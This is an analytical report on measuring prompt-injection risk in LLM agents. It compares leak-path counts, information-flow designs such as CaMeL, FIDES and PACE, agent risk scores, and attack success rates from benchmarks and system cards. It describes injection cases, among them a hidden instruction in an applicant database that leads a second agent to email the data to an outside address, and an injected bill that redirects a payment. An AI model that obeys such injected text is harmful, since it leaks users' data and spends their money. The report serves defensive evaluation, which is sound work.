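The mail filter has two functions that accept data from outsiders, `receive_mail` and `take_user_report`. Neither can make the filter look up a record, so on a strict reading the filter has no private store and no leak paths. If the trained model counts as a private store because its scores can leak training data, the filter has 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 leak paths.

The count stays small because `return_score` is the only way out. If the company added ten more sources of mail, the count would rise to 12. If the assistant's developers added ten tools, each both a source and a way out, the assistant's count would rise from 4 to 12 × 1 × 12 = 144.

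### Labels that follow the data

Developers can enforce limits on these paths with *information-flow control*, in which software attaches labels to data and checks them before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version developed at Microsoft for agents. One label marks each item as trusted or untrusted, and another lists the people who may read it.

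When the model combines several items, the result is untrusted if any item is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every item may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both.

The software then allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced it, and lets data go only to people allowed to read it. Once the support assistant has read a stranger's email, its whole context window is untrusted. The software would therefore block `send_email` without having to determine whether the stranger is hostile.

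It would also block legitimate replies, because every customer's email is untrusted. Costa and colleagues measured this effect with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) tasks with planted prompt injections. With no attack under way, the rules cut the share of banking tasks completed from 98.8% to 37.5%, and of Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%.

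### Separating planning from reading

Labels spread less if the model that chooses the actions never sees the untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how a design called CaMeL does this. A planning model sees only trusted information, such as the user's request, and writes a short program. A second model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each tool call against the rules before making it.

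Suppose a staff member asks the assistant to tell a customer when their parcel will arrive. The planning model might write a program with four steps:

1. Read the customer's email.
2. Have the second model extract the order number.
3. Look up the order.
4. Send the delivery date to the customer.

A hostile email can supply someone else's order number, but it can't add a fifth step. Rules on who may read which data are meant to keep the date from the wrong customer. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an injection changes a recipient's address and CaMeL's checks block the transfer.

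Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They set no rules about data, so they tested only the separation of planning from reading. Across five models, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for most of the 12.9%, while no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. On a separate benchmark without attacks, CaMeL reduced the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models.

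All the attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, the researchers hid an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a group of agents to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first agent never showed the database's contents to its planning model, but it put the summary into its request to a second agent. The second agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

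An analyst who counted paths only within each agent would have missed this one. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed it by making agents send each other instructions separately from data. No attacks succeeded after that, but task completion fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, is more flexible. It hides a tool's result from the planning model only if the result would change the label of the context window. The planning model can pass the hidden result to another tool unread, or open it, which limits what the model may do next. FIDES can also have a second model answer a yes-or-no question about the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a refund. A yes-or-no answer is unlikely to carry an injection, but the researchers did not test this option.

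On AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none against FIDES with them switched on.

### Cutting paths before each action

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a design that works directly on paths. Before each tool call, it graphs where the call's data came from and searches for the lowest-weight set of links to cut so that no path leads from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe action. A second check compares the call's effects with what the user authorised.

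Li and colleagues switched these checks on and off in a sample of test cases. These are the AgentDojo results:

| Checks switched on | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Authority check only | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Complete PACE system | 0.0% | 67.2% |

The path check alone stopped every attack but also most of the honest work, because honest actions often depend on untrusted text just as attacks do. The authority check stopped the attacks while blocking much less honest work. This is evidence against treating every path as equally unacceptable, since whether the user asked for the action matters most.

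In the complete PACE system, the authority check can restore a call that the path check has blocked. This makes the system more useful but removes the guarantee that it cuts every path in its graph. Li and colleagues prove that guarantee only for a stricter version, which they didn't test.

### Security gained and usefulness lost

The main published results are:

| Design | Successful attacks without the design | Successful attacks with it | Effect on tasks completed |
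|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | Down 21.6 points |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 152 | 0 | Down 16 points (office), 29 (travel), 46 (banking) and 46 (Slack) |
| PACE, three models | 48% to 100% | 0% to 8.1% | Down 0.4 to 2.9 points |

The models and attacks differed, so these figures don't rank the designs. The PACE figures are for AgentDojo and cover only the most successful group of attacks on each model.

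Li and colleagues also tested the two earlier designs, with much worse results. On AgentDojo, 28% of the attacks in the worst group succeeded against CaMeL with one of the three models, and 36% with another. On WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, 24% to 40% succeeded against FIDES, compared with 5% to 19% against an agent with no defence.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on WASP in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Their agent Prudentia, built on FIDES, blocked every attack, and they report similar results for FIDES itself. Software that applies the rules correctly can't let untrusted text trigger a forbidden action, so the labels or rules probably differed between the two tests. A company that labelled its data wrongly could lose the protection in the same way.

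Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparisons exaggerate how much defenses reduce an agent's usefulness. Benchmarks let an undefended agent act freely, but real products often ask a person to approve consequential actions. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia.

Prudentia does better partly because its planning model can take the rules into account. It can also ask a person to vouch for an email once, while an ordinary agent might request approval for each of ten actions that follow from it. With fewer requests, people may pay more attention to each one.

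### Harm through permitted actions

An attacker can do harm without breaking any of the rules. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the second model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. Under their design, an observer can also learn something from the choice and order of the agent's tool calls.

Permission systems have the same weakness. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) limit the files, network addresses and other resources that each MCP server can use. They note that access control can't prevent attacks that stay within the permitted actions. The `postmark-mcp` server, for example, leaked messages by sending email, which it had to be allowed to do in order to work.

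FIDES and Prudentia also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so neither protects against a malicious one. An analyst who relied on their labels would have to count tool descriptions as a separate entry point.

Finally, a path count doesn't reflect how likely an attack is to succeed. It counts a stranger's email the same as a registered customer's comment. It also counts a leak through `send_email`, which takes one tool call, the same as a leak through a link in `render_reply`, which may require a staff member to click. Nor does the count depend on the model. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in its coding agent's automatic mode. An agent with the same tools and a more easily misled model would have the same number of paths.

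## What do the scores proposed for LLM agents measure?

Most of the scores proposed for LLM agents in 2026 measure what an agent can do, how well its owner has defended it, or a mixture of the two. One of these scores improves when a well-defended agent becomes more exposed. None of the proposals includes a test of its score against later attacks on real agents.

### Counting visible tools

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, define an agent's attack surface as the number of medium- and high-risk tools that the model can call at a given step. A second version gives each tool a weight:

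| Risk | Kind of tool | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Only reads or searches | 0 |
| Medium | Makes changes that the user can reverse, such as moving a file | 1 |
| High | Does something irreversible, visible to outsiders or involving money, such as sending an email | 4 |

They say they chose 4 because it is the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk action count for more than two medium-risk ones, but 3 would also do this. They also report the same results with 3 or 5 if another setting changes to compensate, so the exact value matters little in their tests.

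In the support assistant, only `send_email` counts, so the attack surface is 1 and the weighted surface is 4. `query_db` adds nothing because it only reads, even though an attacker would want the customer records it reads. Adding web search wouldn't change the score either, although it would create more leak paths. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that labelling tools one at a time misses dangerous combinations.

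Their method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, keeps the count low by hiding tools until the agent needs them. At each step, it finds a sequence of tools that leads to the user's goal and shows the model only the next one. A medium- or high-risk tool stays hidden until the agent's record of the task contains the right authorisation, such as a confirmed recipient. If no trusted step can supply it, the method sends a request for outside help.

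Iyer and Babu tested several ways of choosing tools on 182 simulated tasks with a registry of 100 tools. In 240 attack trials, an email or file contained an instruction to use a dangerous tool, and the simulated agent followed it whenever that tool was available.

| Tools shown to the agent | Average attack surface | Average weighted surface | Injected calls that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 95.00 | 100% |
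| The ten that best match the request's wording | 2.66 | 7.77 | 100% |
| All that could run at that point | 1.51 | 4.74 | 75% |
| The next one needed, whatever its risk | 0.20 | 0.45 | 25% |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0% |

These results are better evidence for the authorisation check than for the count. Showing only the ten best-matching tools cut the attack surface by about 90% but stopped none of the attacks. Adding the authorisation check barely changed the count, from 0.20 to 0.18, but stopped all the attacks that remained. An injected call succeeded if the attacker's chosen tool was available when the attack happened, and the count doesn't record this because it is an average over all steps.

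A low count can also mean that the agent is failing at its job. When Iyer and Babu set the penalty for risk too low, the average surface fell to 0.15, the lowest in the study, but the agent failed half the tasks that required authorisation.

Iyer and Babu repeated the attacks with seven language models in place of the simulated agent. For every model, 25% of the injected calls succeeded without the authorisation check and none succeeded with it. The figures are probably identical more because of the test's design than because the models behave alike. Iyer and Babu had built a dangerous shortcut into 20 of the 80 attack tasks, which is 25%, and where possible they forced the model to pick a tool from a very short list.

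The guarantee holds only if authorisation comes from a trusted source, such as the user's confirmation or verified system data. When Iyer and Babu let injected text write the authorisation, the success rate went back up to 25%. The check also doesn't control how the agent uses an authorised tool. If a staff member approves a reply to a customer, `send_email` becomes available, and a hostile email could still influence what the agent writes or where it sends the message.

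### Attack trees

*MATRA* starts from a specific harm instead of a list of tools. The analyst draws an attack tree, a diagram that breaks the harm into objectives the attacker must achieve and lists the ways to achieve each one.

In the main example, a developer runs an online booking platform and uses OpenClaw to answer customers' emails. The agent can run commands, query the customer database, and send messages by email and Telegram. A malicious customer who wants other customers' records must first manipulate the model and then get the data out.

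The analyst rates the likelihood of each way of doing this as low, moderate or high, based on the attacker's skill and the existing defences. A min-max rule combines the ratings:

1. Within each objective, take the highest rating, because the attacker will choose the easiest way.
2. Across the objectives, take the lowest rating, because the attack fails unless every objective succeeds.

A table then combines this likelihood with the impact of the harm. If low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, each entry is likelihood times impact. Leaking customer records has an impact of 3.

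| Configuration of OpenClaw | Manipulating the model | Getting data out | Combined likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Commands run in a sandbox without network access | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Sandbox, approved email recipients only, and cleaned output | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The sandbox prevents commands from sending data over the network, but OpenClaw's message tool runs outside it. The agent can still email the records to the customer. It can also put them in the URL of an image in a Telegram message, and Telegram loads the image automatically. The easiest way to get data out therefore keeps its high rating, and the risk stays at 9.

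A list of approved recipients closes the email route, and cleaning the output removes links and images that carry data. The risk falls to 3 only when both are in place. The model remains easy to manipulate in every case because the agent has to read customers' emails.

In the support assistant, the same two controls together reduced the path count to zero. The risk in *MATRA* can't fall to zero because the lowest likelihood rating is "low". A minimum above zero seems more realistic, since a control can fail.

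The min-max rule ignores the number of ways in and out, so closing one of two equally easy exits doesn't change the score. The rule can also underestimate or overestimate the likelihood that an attack succeeds. Suppose an attacker can try three independent ways to get data out, each with a 40% chance of success. The rule would use 40%, but the chance that at least one works is about 78%. If an attack needs two independent steps with a 50% chance each, the rule would use 50%, but both succeed only 25% of the time. *MATRA* acknowledges that the rule ignores the number of ways in and out, and recommends also looking at the full set of feasible attacks.

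The same rules can be applied to accidents. In one scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent leaves the word "unpaid" out of its database command and cancels paid bookings too. The published risk is 6, and it falls to 3 if the agent can only read the database. A sandbox doesn't help, because the agent needs the database to do its work.

That 6 comes from a moderate likelihood and a high impact, although the assessment rates the impact of accidental damage to the database as only moderate. The method gives each harm the highest impact rating of any of its causes, and an attacker could do more damage than an accident. With the accident's own impact rating, the risk would be 4.

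### A rating that can rise with exposure

The security company Adversa AI publishes the AI Risk Quadrant, or AIRQ, which rates agents on three scales:

- Attack surface (*A*), from 1 to 10, is how easily an attacker can compromise the agent.
- Blast radius (*B*), from 1 to 10, is how much damage the compromised agent could do.
- Defence (*D*), from 0 to 15, is the strength of its security controls.

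The overall score is

*B* × (*A* × *D*/7 + 5) / (*A* + 5)

and a higher score is better. These are the scores for an agent with a blast radius of 6:

| Defence | Score with *A* = 2 | Score with *A* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.29 | 2.31 |
| 7 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 6.73 | 7.58 |

A larger attack surface lowers the score when defence is below 7 and raises it when defence is above 7. Adversa AI explains that the score measures "AI Risk Appetite", the amount of capability a company can adopt when its defences match its exposure. A narrow agent therefore scores lower than a versatile one with equally strong defences.

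A buyer might reasonably want to know this, but it doesn't measure risk. Given two equally well-defended agents, a company could prefer the one that does more and accept that it gives attackers more opportunities. The published guide to the scores still labels them from "minimal risk" to "critical risk".

Blast radius makes those labels more misleading, because the score is proportional to it even when the agent has no defences. Suppose an undefended agent has an attack surface of 6 and a blast radius of 3. It scores 1.36, which the guide labels critical risk. Its developers then give it access to a command line and cloud credentials, which raises its attack surface to 8 and its blast radius to 9. Its score rises to 3.46, and its label changes to high risk, which is less severe.

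The attack surface scale is closer to the usual meaning of "attack surface". Raters give each of ten factors, such as memory and external data, between 0 and 4 points. They can add as many as 2 more points to a factor for published attacks on that particular agent, up to a maximum of 5 per factor. The factors are weighted, from 7% for output processing to 15% for tool execution.

As a result, news of an attack can improve the overall score. For example, an agent that scores 5 for attack surface, 6 for blast radius and 10 for defence has an overall score of 7.29. If researchers then publish a severe flaw in how it handles external data, a factor with a weight of 14%, raters might add two points to that factor. This would raise the attack surface score to 5.56 and the overall score to 7.35, unless the raters also reduced the defence score.

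### What AIRQ found in 100 agents

In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) applied the ratings to 100 agents in ten classes, such as coding agents and browser agents. They scored each agent's default configuration, so optional controls did not count.

| | Defence below 7 | Defence 7 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface 5 or above | 40 agents | 11 agents |
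| Attack surface below 5 | 16 agents | 33 agents |

Neelou and colleagues conclude that only 11% of the agents are both capable and well defended. The figure depends heavily on the threshold of 5. Adversa AI gives any agent with the lethal trifecta an attack surface score of at least 4.8, and 98 of the 100 agents have the trifecta. If the raters applied that rule throughout, at least 47 of the 49 agents below the threshold must score between 4.8 and 5. Neelou and colleagues note that several well-controlled agents missed the top group because the minimum left them just below 5.

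The minimum of 4.8 has a weak basis. It was 6 in an earlier version, and Adversa AI multiplied it by 4/5 when the formula changed. This rescaling doesn't explain why the minimum was originally 6.

Some of the report's other findings follow partly from how the scores are calculated. Neelou and colleagues report that whether an agent executes tools explains 76% of the variation in blast radius. The two were bound to be related, because the ability to run code counts for 20% of the blast radius score.

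They also found public evidence for only 17% of the defence points they awarded. This helps a buyer decide which of a vendor's claims to trust. But a defence the vendor hasn't documented can earn at most one of three points, so a low defence score may mean that the vendor discloses little.

According to Neelou and colleagues, most confirmed attacks came through connectors, marketplaces and software packages, while most attacks that led from an injection to a harmful action were demonstrations. The incidents described earlier fit this pattern. But the factor that covers configuration, plugins and the supply chain has a weight of only 8%, compared with 12% for direct user input. The external data factor, weighted at 14%, also includes marketplaces, which reduces the mismatch between the weights and the confirmed attacks.

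### Metrics based on behaviour

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose several metrics that a company could calculate from logs of an agent's actions. The Unsafe Action Rate is the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks a security policy. The Policy Adherence Rate is the share of individual actions that comply with the policy.

The Unsafe Action Rate and the Policy Adherence Rate can give very different impressions of the same agent. Suppose an agent takes ten actions in each of 100 scenarios, and in 20 of those scenarios one action is forbidden. Its Unsafe Action Rate is 20%, but its Policy Adherence Rate is 98%. If the developers added a harmless tool that the agent called constantly, its Policy Adherence Rate would rise even if the agent took just as many forbidden actions.

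The proposed Retrieval Risk Score has a similar weakness because it averages the risk of the retrieved documents, weighted by how much the model relies on each. One hostile document with a risk of 1 among nine harmless ones would give a score of only 0.1 if the model relied on all ten equally.

Privilege-Escalation Distance describes the system's design instead of its behaviour. It is the smallest number of steps from an untrusted input to a privileged action, so a larger distance is better. In the support assistant, text passes from `read_email` to the model and from the model to `send_email`, so the distance is 2. Adding another dangerous tool can shorten the distance but can't lengthen it.

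But a useless step can increase the distance. If the developers inserted a program that copied each email from one folder to another before the model read it, the distance would rise to 3 without stopping any attack. An analyst could avoid this by weighting each step by how hard it is for an attacker, but would then have to estimate that difficulty.

Two of the other metrics have more familiar units. Time-to-Contain is the time from the start of an incident until someone or something stops it. Cost-Exploit Susceptibility is the expected amount of money an attacker could make the agent spend in a fixed period. Dehghantanha and Homayoun outline how to test agents on these metrics but give no results for any agent.

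### An inventory of what an agent may do

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) adapts the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, to also record an agent's tools, credentials, memory, approval rules and logs. This record would help anyone who wants to apply the software metric, because the public MCP registry contains no tool definitions.

They also calculate a risk score out of 100 from six inputs:

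- how independently the agent acts
- its most dangerous tool
- the sensitivity of its data
- its exposure to outside systems
- how long its memory lasts
- weaknesses in oversight, such as missing logs or approval steps

Among 13 open-source agents, the average score was 53.5, and AutoGPT scored highest at 71.0. The score's tool input depends on the most dangerous tool, so adding a second, equally dangerous tool does not change that input. Adding logs can lower the score even if the agent keeps all its tools.

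To test the inventory, Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the agents' records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their software detected and correctly classified all 33, as one would expect when comparing two structured files. This shows that the inventory can reveal changes a developer has declared, but it wouldn't reveal a tool that the developer left out.

Dutta and Moharir then scored the same 13 agents with a second formula. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but the formulas gave the same risk label to only 6 of the agents. They recommend using the score to decide which agents to review first and warn against treating it as a safety certificate.

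According to Adversa AI, OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) rates individual vulnerabilities in a deployed agent, whereas AIRQ rates the whole agent. The sum of an agent's vulnerability scores would fall to zero once its developers had fixed every known flaw, even if the agent could still read emails from strangers and send out customer records.

### A draft benchmark with 55 metrics

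*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader proposal from staff at the telecoms company China Mobile. They submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The July 2026 draft is a working document, not a standard, and expires in January 2027.

The draft has 55 metrics in four groups: the model, its interactions, its operation and basic security. Each metric is the percentage of tests that the agent passes. Some metrics cover attacks, such as hidden instructions in web pages, while others cover bias, compliance labels or how long the operator keeps logs. Each group's score is a weighted average of its metrics, and the total score, out of 100, is a weighted average of the group scores.

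Evaluators may change the weights to suit the agent and its use. This is sensible for a company with particular concerns, but it makes totals hard to compare. For example, an agent that scores 95, 50, 60 and 90 in the four groups has a total of 73.75 (medium risk) with equal weights, but 85 (low risk) with weights of 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%.

An average can also hide a serious defect. Han and colleagues partly guard against this by classifying an agent as low-risk only if it scores at least 80 and has no medium- or high-risk defects. But they don't say how to classify an agent that scores 85 and has one high-risk defect.

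A single score can also hide the effect of the language model an agent uses. The trial on OpenClaw used two models, one running locally and one supplied by an outside service. On a task with a mismatched download, the local model saved the wrong file and wrote a false summary, while the outside model noticed the problem and stopped. The draft records a single score of 0 for this metric, which doesn't show that changing the model prevented the failure.

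Two other metrics, including the one for hidden instructions, have scores of 66.7. Two passes in three tests would produce that figure, so some of the results may come from very few tests. Han and colleagues warn that readers may mistake a score for proof of absolute security or apply it to every version of a product. They recommend publishing the test conditions with the result.

### The scores compared

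For the support assistant, the design-based scores respond differently to the same changes. The table assumes the same *MATRA* ratings as the OpenClaw example.

| Version of the assistant | Leak paths | Weighted tool count | Risk under *MATRA* | Privilege-Escalation Distance | AIRQ's minimum for attack surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| With web search added | 9 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
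| With recipients restricted and links removed | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Only the path count changes when the developers add web search. The weighted tool count and the distance stay the same in all three versions because the model can still call `send_email`. An analyst could lower them by deciding that an email to staff is no longer dangerous, but neither method has a rule for that decision.

The proposals also differ in whether a developer could improve the result by adding something dangerous, and in how much support there is for their numbers:

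| Score | Can adding a dangerous tool improve the result? | Do raters agree? | Where do the weights come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted tool count | No, but it may change nothing | Two people labelled the tools; no agreement figure | An order of severity |
| *MATRA* | No, but it may change nothing | Not tested | Expert judgement and fixed tables |
| AIRQ overall score | Yes | Raters may differ; no agreement figure | Editorial judgement |
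| Unsafe Action Rate | Possibly, if the agent uses it in place of a forbidden action | Not tested | No weights |
| Privilege-Escalation Distance | No, but it may change nothing | Not tested | Every step counts as 1 by default |
| AgentRiskBOM score | Probably not | Tested with two formulas, not two people | Rules chosen by its designers |
| IETF draft | Yes, if the agent passes most of the new tests | Not tested | Chosen by each evaluator |

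Testing agreement between raters would take fairly little work. Iyer and Babu's two annotators labelled the tools separately, so Iyer and Babu could have published how often the labels matched. Instead, they settled each disagreement by choosing the higher risk. The annotators disagreed, for example, over whether changing a calendar event is high-risk if the event is a legal deadline. The answer depends on the company using the tool, so even careful raters could reasonably differ.

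For AIRQ, an AI pipeline gathers public evidence, assigns the scores and checks them, and people review the results it flags. Adversa AI says repeated runs on the same evidence give extremely close base scores. That would show the pipeline is consistent, but an independent team might still interpret the evidence differently.

Testing the scores against real attacks is harder, partly because some scores already use attacks as an input. AIRQ adds points to an agent's attack surface when someone publishes a flaw in that agent, so agents with more published flaws will tend to have larger attack surfaces. A fair test of AIRQ would have to use attacks that happened after its ratings were published.

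## Can attack success rates supply the probability that the software metric leaves out?

Manadhata and Wing set the probability of exploitation at 1 for every function because nobody can predict which functions contain an undiscovered flaw. Testers can measure something similar for an LLM application by sending it thousands of injected instructions and calculating the attack success rate, the share that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but it depends too much on the attacker and the surrounding software to replace the 1 in a measurement of an application's design.

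### How a benchmark produces a success rate

At its 2024 release, the AgentDojo benchmark had 97 ordinary tasks and 629 test cases, each pairing a task with an attacker's goal. The user's request is honest, but the benchmark inserts the attacker's text at a placeholder in the files, emails or web pages that the agent reads.

*How We Evaluate Model Risk*, by Hofer, Fischer and Baader, illustrates this with an electricity bill. In the normal version, the file lists an amount to pay. In the version under attack, it ends with a note that the bill is out of date and that the agent should pay a different bank account. A program can then check the simulated bank's records to see whether the payment went through, which detects a successful attack even if the agent's final answer doesn't mention it. AgentDojo also records whether the agent completed the user's task, because an agent that did nothing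 would have a perfect security score.

A tester could use the same method to measure an attack success rate for each entry point in the support assistant. Suppose the tester puts 500 instructions in emails and the same 500 in comments on help pages. If 10 of the emails and 2 of the comments make the assistant send out a customer's record, the rates are 2% for `read_email` and 0.4% for `fetch_page`.

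The rate also depends on which attacks the tester counts. In one set of browser tests, Anthropic counted only attacks that the agent encountered. If a tester plants 100 attacks and the agent reads 50 and obeys 5, the rate is 10% if the tester counts only the attacks the agent read and 5% if the tester counts all 100.

WASP, the benchmark for web browsing, counts an attack as a partial success if the agent starts to follow the injected instructions, and as a complete success if the agent achieves the attacker's goal. The attacker can only post text on working copies of sites such as GitLab and Reddit. In the original 2025 tests, partial success reached 86% for some agents, but complete success never rose above 17%. WASP's designers called this "security by incompetence", because many agents were easily diverted but then failed at the attacker's task.

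Agents that are too weak to complete an attack lose that protection as they improve. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger models were more vulnerable to malicious MCP tools because they were better at using tools and following instructions. A low rate of complete attack success is therefore reassuring only if partial success is also rare.

### Results for current models

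The most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September. Some come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which built it with the British and American government AI institutes and model developers. It uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions, selected because they worked against several models. These are the chances that an attacker succeeds at least once:

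| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 tries, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. These differences are large enough to matter to a buyer, although the tests may not have treated every company's safeguards alike.

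TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct injection attacks in an August 2026 update but on 3.77% of indirect ones. For the support assistant, this would suggest a higher success rate for attacks through `read_email` than through `staff_chat`. But the article notes that these percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

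Anthropic breaks its results down by the kind of agent. The table compares the Gray Swan benchmark with the other tests of Fable 5.1 in the same document:

| Kind of agent | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 tries | Other tests, per try | Other tests with extra safeguards, per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.3% | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Tool use | 0.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Computer use through the screen | 4.1% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
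| Web browsing | Not reported | 2.64% | 0% |

The weakest kind of agent differs between the two sets of tests. Computer-use agents are much more vulnerable than coding agents on the benchmark but much less vulnerable in the other tests. An analyst who used these attack success rates as weights would rank the entry points differently depending on the test.

These categories are also broader than single entry points. A coding agent may read a README file, a bug report and the output of a command, and one rate covers all three. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is more specific, with separate attacks through a tool's name, description, parameters and results. Its highest success rate was 75.83%, but it tested models from 2025. Shahriar and colleagues found many benchmarks for user queries and tool responses but few for messages between agents, so an analyst would have to guess some of the rates.

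### How persistence changes the rate

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A stranger can send the support assistant 100 emails in an afternoon, although someone may notice.

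Real attempts aren't fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for an older model, which can be compared with the formula:

| Tries | Measured success | Prediction from the single-try rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is nearly right for ten tries but far too high for a hundred, probably because some scenarios are easy to break and others are very hard. Suppose an attacker always succeeds in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate is 10%, and it stays at 10% however many times the attacker tries. If the attacker instead had a 10% chance per try in every scenario, a hundred tries would break almost all of them. The single-try rate is the same in both cases, so a tester has to measure repeated attempts directly.

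Sending one message to many targets raises a similar problem. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each email had a 0.1% chance of success and the outcomes were independent, the attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But identical emails read by the same model may mostly succeed or fail together, so the true figure could be much lower or, for a well-tested email, close to 100%.

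### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Many early tests used a fixed list of injections, which developers can train a defence to block. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from October 2025, tested a series of published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attackers who knew each defence and adapted to it. The attacks broke most of the defences. The original evaluations of many of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

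Testers now often use automated attackers that use failed attempts to improve their next ones. In Hofer and colleagues' system, one model writes an injection, the agent responds, and another model judges how close the attack came to its goal. The system then rewinds the agent to its earlier state and tries an improved injection, repeating until the attack succeeds or the system reaches its compute limit.

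Anthropic's coding tests show how much attack success rates depend on the attacker. Gray Swan ran two versions of an automated attacker called Shade on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 tries at each. Gray Swan had trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The probes in the last column are safeguards that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

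| Model, with extended reasoning | Original Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The stronger attacker changed the ranking as well as the rates. Opus 5 looked more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 against the original Shade, but it had the highest success rate of the four against the stronger version. Hofer and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound on risk but say that the order of the models holds for the same attacker and tasks. That may be true of their tests, but the Shade results show that a stronger attacker can change the order.

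The rates may also be higher than real attackers would achieve. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios it used for the test, and Anthropic calls the stronger version's advantages "highly permissive". Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, can't rewind it, and risk discovery with each attempt. A measured rate can still be too low, though, because someone may find a better attack.

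### Rates that belong to the whole application

A success rate measured on a product may be a poor measure of the model the product is named after. Anthropic's safety filters redirect some requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8, when the requests look like hacking. In the original Shade test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

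The same thing happened with the stronger attacker. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a success. The filter was meant to prevent one kind of misuse, but it made the product more vulnerable to another. The 56.87% figure is still right for customers, who also get the fallback, but it would be wrong for an application that used Fable 5.1 without the fallback.

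Safeguards don't reduce every model's rate by the same proportion either. Against the stronger Shade, the probes prevented about 77% of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 but only 19% of those on Sonnet 5. So an analyst can't measure a model and a safeguard separately and multiply the two rates.

Rates also go out of date quickly. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports no successful attacks in 200 tries in a coding environment. When the same model controlled a computer through its screen, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th try, or 57.1% with safeguards. Seven months later, the tests of Fable 5.1 found far more successful attacks in coding than in computer use. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November, ten weeks after publishing those results.

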